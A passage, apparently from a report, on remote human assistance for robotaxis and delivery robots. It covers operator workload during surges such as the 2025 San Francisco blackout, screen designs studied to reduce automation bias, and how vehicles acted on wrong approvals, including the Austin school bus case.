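*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the maximum number of robots one operator could serve also depended on the order of service, and on how much neglect and interaction times varied as well as on their averages. Two fleets with the same fan-out can therefore need different numbers of operators.

None of these orders accounts for harm. A car on a level crossing should come before ten delivery robots at the kerb, even if helping it takes five minutes. Olsen and Goodrich discussed ranking robots by a computed measure of need and gave an example of how that can fail. If the measure is lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list, although the best decision may be to abandon it. An urgency measure for road vehicles would need to include where the vehicle has stopped and whom it is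 blocking.

### When no answer comes

If no answer arrives in time, the robot can stop safely, act anyway or pass its request to another person.

A robot at the kerb loses only time by stopping. A car halfway into a junction is already in the way, so it would have to ask for help early enough to stop somewhere harmless. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, argues that how a car waits for help should affect how the industry classifies it. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, he would count it as level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, which means it can operate within its area without a person ready to take over. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

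If a robot acts when its operator hasn't answered, management by consent becomes management by exception. The drones that armed and fired unless someone vetoed the action within 30 seconds worked this way, and their supervisors lost the least capacity to waiting. The queue stays short because unanswered requests leave it when their time runs out.

If robots may act when nobody answers in time, some of their actions go unchecked. If delivery robots at blocked pavements set off after 15 seconds without a response, and ten operators are working at 95% load, about 8% of the robots would enter the road without an operator having opened the request. If requests arrived at 30 a minute and the operators could answer only 20, at least a third would. Surges usually have an unusual cause, such as a storm or a street closure, which also makes the robots' proposals more likely to be wrong. Letting robots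 act without an answer is therefore reasonable only for requests they could have settled alone, such as those that Waymo's software often answers itself before an agent does.

Passing the request to a second person works well when one operator is stuck on a hard case and a colleague is free. It helps little when requests surge across the whole team, because the colleague has a queue too. The second person also has to start from the beginning and may feel rushed because the request has already waited a minute. A fleet could keep a small reserve team for requests that have waited too long, but its members would have to be idle for much of an ordinary day, so the team would be easy to cut to save money.

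### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police directed traffic at some junctions.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of the outage. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote agent for a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

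Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, he said, they were meeting more dark junctions and sending more requests. Remote staff took longer than usual to respond, so some cars stayed stopped at the junctions. A Waymo spokesperson told the paper that just over 800 of the company's cars had entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages there to the state regulator, or about two per car. City officials said these stops lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

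At least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, contrasted that with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

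Waymo paused its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had not cancelled trips in progress, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiment, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

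The number of crossings alone does not explain the backlog. If all 7,000 had needed a half-minute check, five or six people could have done the roughly 58 hours of work between noon and 11 p.m. Two months later, Waymo reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide. But requests that arrive at once need far more staff than the same number spread evenly over the day. If 400 of the 800 cars had asked within the same five minutes, keeping up would have taken 40 operators working without a pause. A check at a gridlocked junction may also have taken much longer than half a minute, and stopped cars may have asked again.

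The queue formula assumes that each robot sends requests independently of the others. A power cut breaks that assumption because it makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time. A fleet could therefore run for months at a comfortable load and still be unprepared for a power cut.

Poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse. Smith, who called this speculation, wrote that he had seen the industry struggle to rank, assign and reassign requests when there are too many, and that this can cause delays to spiral. Some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so operators may have had to free particular ones first. A system that treats each car as a separate request would not show them which. Smith also wondered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received or had lost their connection, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. The outage also knocked out cellular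 networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

All of this is evidence that overload caused delays, but not that the operators approved crossings carelessly. Nobody has published how many requests they answered, how long they spent on each or how many crossings they refused. They may have kept checking each junction properly, which would have lengthened the queue, or they may have hurried and approved crossings they would have questioned on a quiet day.

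Waymo responded partly by having its cars ask for confirmation less often. The company said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Jain said at the hearing that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing urgent problems. It would not disclose the ratio of operators to cars or say when it would be able to respond faster.

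Fewer requests will shorten the queue in the next blackout. If the cars were nearly always right about dark junctions, dropping those checks will also raise the share of wrong proposals among the remaining requests, which should make errors easier to catch. But no person will check when a car misreads a dark junction. Waymo has not said how often operators had stopped a car from making a bad crossing, so it is unclear how much this matters.

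## Screen designs that raise or lower the catch rate

A company that cannot hire more operators can still change what its current operators see and must do before approving an action. Some designs make operators study the scene, while others let them study only the proposal. Most designs that encourage checking also take time or lead operators to refuse more good proposals, and these drawbacks have to be weighed against the higher catch rate.

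### One recommended path or several to choose from

An operator shown two unranked paths, one to the left of a van and one to the right, has to look at the van to choose between them, whereas an operator shown a single path with an approve button only has to check whether anything looks wrong with it.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. In one block of 60 missions, they saw the two vehicles side by side. In another, the software recommended one by outlining it in yellow and drawing it larger, and it recommended the wrong vehicle in 17.5% of missions. With recommendations, the students chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 85% without, and were about a second faster.

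That 89% is compatible with very different catch rates. If the students accepted every right recommendation, they caught only 37% of the wrong ones. If they accepted 97% of the right ones, they caught about half of the wrong ones, and if they accepted 87%, they caught them all. The students were slightly better at judging whether the software's information was accurate when the software made no recommendation (94% compared with 93%), which suggests that they looked at the information a little more closely.

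Hiding the recommendation would create far more errors than it prevented if the robot's proposals were right 99 times in 100 and an operator working alone were right 85 times in 100. Unranked options make more sense when operators judge the scene well by themselves, as they probably do with cones and parked vans.

### Picking a path or drawing one

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of guiding automated cars through simulated motorway road works. With path planning, participants clicked on one of up to three paths that the software suggested. With waypoint guidance, they placed points that the software joined up, and with trajectory guidance they drew the path with the mouse. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote operation. They had 120 seconds to resolve between one and four simultaneous requests.

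| | Path planning | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Total drift from the lane centre (lower is better) | 290 | 471 | 570 |

Participants also missed the most requests with trajectory guidance, and the gap was widest with four requests. They clearly preferred path planning. (The satisfaction results are contradictory. The paper's summary reports lower satisfaction with path planning, but its results section gives path planning the best score.)

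Colley and colleagues did not plant any wrong proposals, so their study did not measure whether people catch them. They note that their version of path planning relied on at least one correct path being offered. The drift figures probably also favour path planning, because suggested paths that follow the lanes will stay closer to the centre than a line drawn with a mouse.

Colley and colleagues recommend path planning as the default, with waypoints for cases where no suggested path works. This would help operators who notice that all the paths are bad, but those who assume that one must be right would pick the least bad path and never open the waypoint tool. A "none of these" button beside the paths might help by presenting refusal as a choice.

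### Judging before the proposal appears

Another approach is to show operators the scene before the robot's proposed action. In an invented example, a car stops behind a lorry and sends its video without a path. The operator marks which side to pass on before the car's proposed path appears. An operator who chose the left then has a reason to stop and think if the car proposes the right.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two related designs on 199 online workers. The workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, so that they could replace it. A simulated AI suggested answers, but in a quarter of the questions it had failed to recognise the key ingredient. Some workers gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked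 a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

| | No suggestion | Suggestion shown immediately | Judge first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but workers who never saw a suggestion still did much better on those questions. Results did not differ reliably between the designs, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting or clicking.

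Overall accuracy barely changed, so the workers must have lost some accuracy on the questions where the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table puts their accuracy on those questions at 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If the same differences held in a queue where 3% of proposals are wrong, the three designs would gain about 6 right answers per 1,000 requests on wrong proposals and lose about 49 on good ones. They would be worthwhile only if a mistake on a wrong proposal were at least eight times as bad as a mistake on a good one. That is plausible for a car that might hit someone, but less so for a delivery robot choosing between two pavements.

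The designs also add time to each request. In the earlier queue of ten operators at 80% load, an extra 5 seconds per request would raise the average wait from 6 seconds to about 40. Adding two operators would reduce it to about 4 seconds.

Enforced delays are worse for the queue. If a 30-second delay were added to a 30-second review, ten operators could answer only 10 requests a minute, and the backlog would grow without limit. Operators could work on another request during the delay, but that would defeat its purpose, which is to make them look at the scene. Some operators would probably just wait for the button to become active. Enforced delays also failed in the research on rare targets.

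### A critic for the operator's own plan

The operator can instead propose a plan for the software to comment on. For example, the operator might draw a path round a skip, and the software might display, "This path passes 40 centimetres from the parked van. Its door could open." This design leaves the operator to assess the scene. Because the comments concern the operator's own reasoning, they may also be harder to ignore than a general warning.

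*Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) describes a system that uses part of this idea. The operator clicks waypoints and the software turns them into a smooth path. The vehicle then checks whether the path is feasible and safe. If it isn't, the operator has to draw another; otherwise the operator reviews the path again and can still reject it, for example because the traffic has changed.

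An experienced operator used the system to take a prototype taxi through a construction site on a German test track, seven times by drawing paths and seven times by driving remotely with a steering wheel. The drawn paths kept further from obstacles than the driven ones. These runs show that the method works, but they did not test whether the vehicle's check catches bad paths or whether the operator's final review adds anything. The operator may approve a path without looking because the vehicle has already accepted it, which would bring automation bias back at the last step.

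With a critic, the operator also has to draw something for every request. In the ROADS simulator, each request needed at least ten inputs with trajectory guidance or seven with waypoints, compared with three with path planning, unless participants zoomed out. A critic therefore suits rare and difficult requests better than routine ones.

### Confidence on the screen

If a robot reports low confidence only when it is more likely to be wrong, operators can save their attention for those proposals. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a test of this idea in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated vehicle missions. The software recommended the right plan 75% of the time. Half of the students also saw a confidence rating, "somewhat" or "highly" confident, with each recommendation.

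The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did use them. When the software was only somewhat confident, the students caught more of the wrong recommendations, refused more of the right ones and took longer to decide. In signal detection terms, the labels moved the students' criterion up and down, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

A good confidence label could raise the overall catch rate but lower it for mistakes the robot makes with high confidence. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. The robot marks 200 proposals as low confidence, including 30 of the wrong ones, and marks the other 20 wrong proposals as high confidence. An operator with a d′ of 2 who follows the accuracy rule would catch 16 of the 50 without labels and about 21 with them, but the catch rate for the high-confidence mistakes would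 fall from 32% to 20%. The robot's most surprising errors, such as completely misreading a scene, are the most likely to be labeled high confidence.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe mixed results from other work. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw up-to-date confidence information about a system that advised them about ice were less prone to automation bias, but they commonly disagreed with every low-confidence recommendation, even though some were right. Bartlett and McCarley gave people percentages or odds in other experiments and found no improvement. The 94% and 98% path labels in the Waymo patent application would probably have a similar effect to the students' labels, moving operators towards one path without making them better at judging either.

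### Reasons and predicted outcomes

A robot can also explain its proposal. Researchers call this transparency, and many of them use a model developed by Chen and colleagues that has three levels. The first covers what the machine is trying to do, the second its reasons, and the third what it expects to happen if the person agrees. For a car, the levels might be "get past the stopped bus", "the bus has its hazard lights on" and "the car will be in the opposite lane for six seconds". (This example is invented.)

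In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested these levels of transparency on people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. The software suggested a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions at each level, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency led people to use the software's advice more accurately, without adding time or workload.

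Later work is less consistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, describes a study in which people accepted more good proposals and refused more bad ones as the detail increased. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that other studies found no benefit, or a bias towards agreeing with the machine. In two earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, students got better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and others, people given more detail caught fewer wrong proposals.

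In the RoboLeader experiments, reasons helped participants who had the one-route map, but Wright and colleagues found that adding more detail did not help. Reasons can also persuade people without informing them. An operator who reads that the bus has its hazard lights on may take this as proof that someone has checked the scene, but the path may still be dangerous even if the lights are on.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and others in which extra detail helped people refuse wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. They suggest that people who use a reliable system may not read the detail closely enough. Extra detail may therefore be less helpful to operators of robot fleets, whose software is probably more reliable than most of the simulated advisers.

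How the screen presents detail seems to matter as much as the amount. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, one group saw bars with the software's final score for each vehicle. Another group saw the same bars with symbols for every factor the software had used, such as traffic. The second group had more to read but made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds, compared with 19.9 for the first. A missing symbol also showed that the software had left out a factor. A remote assistance screen could do this by marking every person the car has detected, so that an operator who sees three people at a crossing but only two marks can tell that the car has missed someone.

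Operators may not need control over how much detail they see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who chose their own level of detail were no more accurate than people with a fixed level.

Predicted outcomes also have a limit, because a machine may not carry out the plan it described. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language models for everyday tasks, found that the model got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases where it had a high-quality plan, mostly because it chose invalid actions or the wrong details for a step. An operator who approves a good description of a manoeuvre has therefore not checked the manoeuvre itself.

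### Steps an operator must complete before approving

Designers can require an operator to do something before the approve button works, such as marking the main hazard or naming what the plan assumes. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca and colleagues tested some simple ones. The aim is to make operators think instead of approving out of habit.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before approving plans written by a language model. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical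 step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and the group that considered a failed step overlooked the most. The difference between those two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. However, in their analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. This study is therefore not evidence that a required question works better than no question. Participants also rated the failed-step question as more helpful, although it did worse, so operators' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a screen.

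In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a checklist for reviewing an AI agent's work. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent had correctly finished web tasks, such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They saw the agent's work as a flowchart, as text with clickable evidence, or as a checklist of requirements and assumptions, with each requirement ticked or left blank.

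| | Flowchart | Text with evidence | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right results judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time for a wrong result | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |

People who wrongly accepted a result often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The list may have helped because it showed what the agent had failed to find, which the flowchart did not. But each design had its own three tasks, so the mistakes in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by the same group. The group's interface for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

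Required steps can also become routine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others. An operator who has to mark a hazard could similarly mark the nearest cyclist every time and approve the path without looking at the gap behind the van.

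Requiring a check specific to the proposed manoeuvre is probably better than requiring a general one. In an invented example, a car proposes to turn across a cycle lane, and the approve button works only after the operator has played the last five seconds of rear-camera video. This shows the operator the evidence relevant to the turn, but it adds at least five seconds to the request and is useless if the danger comes from the front.

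### Highlights and changing warnings

A screen can draw attention to a risk by highlighting it, or by changing a warning's colour, position or wording so that operators don't get used to it. There is no good evidence from remote assistance that either method works. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, all three designs included screenshots in which the researchers had highlighted the relevant information in yellow. Some people still missed it, and some didn't open all the screenshots. One participant also took the highlights as a reason to agree, accepting a wrong result after noting that all the expected evidence was there.

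If a screen outlines every detected pedestrian in red, an operator may learn to look for red outlines instead of pedestrians, and so overlook those the software missed. Highlighting areas that no camera can see, such as the space behind a van, would avoid part of this problem by showing the operator where the car lacks information.

Varying a warning's appearance should keep people noticing it for longer. But an operator who receives 50 requests in a morning will probably get used to the variations too, and a warning that looks different each time takes longer to read. Showing fewer warnings would work better than redesigning them every week.

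### Question wording and default answers

A yes/no question about one fact is quick to answer, but the wording determines what happens when the operator doesn't look. Suppose a car stops at a dark junction, the operator's screen shows "Is the junction clear?", and the car drives on if the answer is yes. An operator in the habit of pressing "yes" sends the car across. If the screen shows "Is anyone in the junction?" instead, the same habit keeps the car waiting, so the mistake causes a delay rather than putting someone at risk.

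This protection may not last. If 990 of 1,000 junctions are empty, an operator will soon learn that "no" is nearly always right and start answering "no" out of habit. Mixing the two wordings would break the habit but also cause slips, because operators would sometimes answer the question they expected to see.

A question with more than two answers is harder to answer by habit. A self-driving car could ask its remote operator how many lanes are open, keep its own count hidden, and move only if the two numbers match. An operator who pressed a random number from one to four would disagree with the car about 75% of the time, whether or not the car was right. A manager would see this rubber-stamping in the log within an hour, whereas an operator who always says "yes" looks normal. The method fails if the answer is nearly always two lanes, because operators can then press "two" by habit. Each disagreement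 also requires a second look.

Defaults affect how much effort each answer takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Many approval screens could easily make approving a proposal easier than refusing it. Suppose the "approve" button is already highlighted, so the operator only has to press Enter, while refusing means opening a menu, choosing a reason and drawing another path. Refusing then takes perhaps 20 seconds longer, and an operator who is unsure and has four cars waiting will be inclined to approve. The yellow outline in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment was a mild form of the same thing, so their results combine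 the effect of the advice with the effect of highlighting it.

The simplest remedy is to make refusing as easy as approving. The screen could start with neither button selected, and the operator could refuse with one click, after which the robot would stay put until the operator or a colleague supplied an alternative. Making approvals harder instead would add a lot of work. Two extra seconds on each of 1,140 requests an hour would take 38 minutes, or nearly two-thirds of one operator's time. Designers could reserve the extra step for approvals that would do the most harm if wrong, such as entering a level crossing.

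### Which designs researchers have tested under time pressure

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about uncrewed vehicles. People with 12 seconds were less accurate and reported a higher workload. Making the automation more transparent improved accuracy but did not undo the harm of the shorter limit. Operators who are short of time may not be able to use an explanation meant to help them.

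The missile experiment described earlier, in which people worked under time pressure, also provides some evidence about single recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues set a 60-second limit, but their students usually decided in under 20 seconds, so the deadline probably put little pressure on them. The ROADS participants had a real deadline and up to four cars waiting, but no planted errors.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft showed a countdown when they tested confidence labels, but did not vary the time allowed. Neither did the experiments that had people judge first, wait or answer required questions, and the people who used the list of requirements took several minutes over each result. No study here used planted errors to test critics, changing warnings or reworded questions, with or without a deadline. The 2025 and 2026 studies that planted errors used simulated military vehicles, writing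 plans and finished web tasks, and none involved a robot waiting in traffic.

A design that works when operators have time may not work when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. Required steps and judging first are the designs most at risk of failing under time pressure, because they work by slowing people down, and a busy operator will look for the fastest way through them. Even the 12-second limit may be generous, since Waymo says its agents spend only seconds on a request.

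## What the robot does with a wrong approval

A wrong approval causes no harm until the robot acts on it. The robot's on-board check can stop some wrongly approved actions, but it is weakest on the question the robot referred to the operator.

### From the click to the movement

When the operator's answer arrives over the mobile network, the robot compares it with its current sensor data, which is newer than the picture the operator saw. The robot then carries out the instruction, waits, refuses, or sends another request.

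In Waymo's letter to Markey, McNamara described a car that waited after a remote assistant suggested a route, because a cyclist was about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

According to Motional, its car may refuse a remote agent's path if, for example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb or a vehicle appears while the agent is drawing it. The car then stays put until it and the agent have a new solution. It also rejects any suggestion to drive over a kerb or cut across a parking lot. If nothing works, the car remains stopped and the company may send someone out to it.

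Asking would be pointless, though, if the robot still enforced every rule when it checked the answer. When a Motional car asks about crossing a lane divider, approval is useful only if it lets the car cross. The car therefore cannot reject the approval just because the manoeuvre crosses the divider, but it can still check everything else, such as whether another car is coming. Motional says its cars reject manoeuvres that break driving rules, but it does not explain which rules an agent's approval can relax.

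### What the sensors can test

| What is wrong with the approved action | Can the on-board check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian has stepped into the path since the robot asked | Usually, if the sensors detect the person |
| The path crosses a kerb or touches a parked car | Usually |
| The approval has expired | Yes, if approvals carry a time limit |
| The path leads through something the sensors detect badly, such as glass | Often not |
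| A worker is standing behind a van | Not until the worker comes into view |
| The operator misread a sign, signal or gesture that the robot asked about | Only if the robot has other evidence |

The robot's check of an approval works best on things the robot can measure itself, but it can fail even there. A delivery robot run by Coco Robotics crashed into a glass bus shelter after a remote operator decided to steer it around one of the posts and through the shelter. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said dull weather had also made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The operator chose this route rather than confirming one the robot had proposed. But if the robot had proposed it, the same sensor problem would have affected both its planning and its check of the approval.

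### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can be right when the operator gives it and wrong by the time the robot moves. The table gives the one-way network delays, in milliseconds, that the companies reported to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | none reported |
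| Nuro | 200 | none reported |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | none reported |
| Zoox | none reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | none reported | none reported |

Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no research or federal standard on how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The limit for assistance is probably higher, because an assisted car keeps steering and braking by itself. Even in May Mobility's worst case, the round trip takes only a second, usually less time than the agent spends thinking.

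One defence is to put a time limit on each approval. DuPuis wrote that May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, though she did not give the limit. A short limit penalises careful operators. If approvals lapsed eight seconds after the request, an operator who answered in three seconds without looking would be in time, but one who studied a difficult junction for ten seconds would have to start again.

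Checking the scene again just before moving avoids that problem, but it catches only the changes the robot can recognise. Suppose an agent correctly tells a car that the school bus ahead has no active signals, and the bus driver switches on the red lights two seconds later. The car has to detect the lights itself and discard the old answer. If it asked because it couldn't make out the lights, it may not notice the change.

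Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". A car can detect such a conflict only in the parts of the scene that it perceives correctly.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer by a remote assistant comes from Austin, Texas. The main source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

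At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no barrier between the two directions. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo.

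An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, four of them before the assistant answered. Texas law required all six to stop and stay stopped. There was no crash.

NTSB gives no reason for the answer. The assistant rejected a correct reading of the scene rather than approving a wrong one, and the "No" released the car. A habit of agreeing would have kept the car waiting, though an operator who mostly sees buses with their lights off could get used to saying "No". The assistant may also have had a poor view of the lights or misunderstood the two-part question. The case shows that a car can act on a wrong answer, but it is not evidence of rubber-stamping.

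The lack of a US driving licence or an out-of-date picture is unlikely to explain the assistant's wrong answer, though Markey's staff asked about both. The Waymo assistants who need only a foreign licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so a picture a second or two old would probably have supported the same answer. The staff also asked why the car followed the advice, and that question is harder to dismiss.

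### Why the car had little to set against the answer

The car stopped for the bus before anyone advised it to, so its software presumably gave some weight to the possibility that the signals were active. It asked because it was not sure. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the software put the chance of active signals at 60% and treated assistants as right 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the signals are active after a "No":

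(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 7%.

A car that had been 99% sure would still put the chance at 84% after the same answer, and could stay where it was. But robots mostly ask the operator when their own evidence is weak, which is also when they are least able to overrule a wrong reply.

The result also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If an assistant said "No" to 95% of these questions whether or not the signals were active, the answer would carry no information, and the chance that the signals were active would stay at 60%. Software that still assumed a reliable assistant would calculate a 7% risk of breaking the law when the real risk was 60%. Waymo has not published how its software combines an answer with its own reading. The software may record the answer as a fact without calculating a probability.

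A more cautious design could have the car ask a second assistant before passing a possible school bus. Another "No" would cut the chance to 0.4% if the two judged independently. But both would see the same video, so they could easily make the same mistake. The car could instead wait until the bus pulled away, but if it had mistaken a parked coach for a school bus, it might block the lane for an hour.

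### A working collision check and a broken law

A collision check cannot catch a wrong answer about the law, because drivers must wait for a school bus even if the road ahead is empty. An earlier fault in Waymo's software, which involved no remote assistant, shows this. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses drove on too early because their software had determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

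Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 citations but no collisions, and it said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" as the cars went past.

Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January case. The new software no longer prioritizes staying out of other vehicles' way over waiting for a school bus with active signals. This change presumably helps only when the car has identified the bus and its signals, and the assistant's answer was wrong on that point.

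NHTSA opened a query on 6 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the update failed, and it is unclear from published accounts how many of the later incidents involved remote assistance. If several did, correcting the driving software alone would not be enough.

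The NTSB may eventually explain the remote assistant's answer. Its investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation was still open in November.

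### What the companies promised

Markey's staff wrote that the Austin case cast doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The companies made different promises in their letters, however. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck would not accept an unsafe recommendation. James Owens, Nuro's chief legal officer, described a system designed to override any input that could create a safety risk. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that the company validates this with every software release.

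Tesla's letter lists limits on remote commands. For example, the car must be stationary before an operator takes direct control, and the software checks connection quality. The letter does not state that the car rejects bad advice, though Tesla may have told Markey's staff so separately.

The Austin case is compatible with McNamara's narrower promise, since the assistant suggested no path and NTSB's account doesn't indicate that anything was blocking the car's way. But it counts against the broader assurance that a remote assistant's mistake cannot lead to dangerous driving. The car made the final decision to move, as Waymo says its cars always do, but it relied on false information from a human.

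### Other wrong answers on record

Few other cases are public. In 2022, a delivery robot run by Serve Robotics crossed police tape into a crime scene in Los Angeles. Serve's operators assist its robots at every intersection, and one had taken control of this robot. The operator stopped at the tape, then continued when bystanders lifted it and apparently waved the robot through. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said the robot would never have crossed without a human's go-ahead, according to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database. Serve's rule was to find another route, and the company told Gizmodo that the cause was human error.

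This operator was controlling the robot, so the decision was not a confirmation. The case still resembles the one in Austin because a human misjudged what a signal meant and the robot could not correct the mistake. The robot was prevented from crossing on its own, but that safeguard ended once the human gave the go-ahead.

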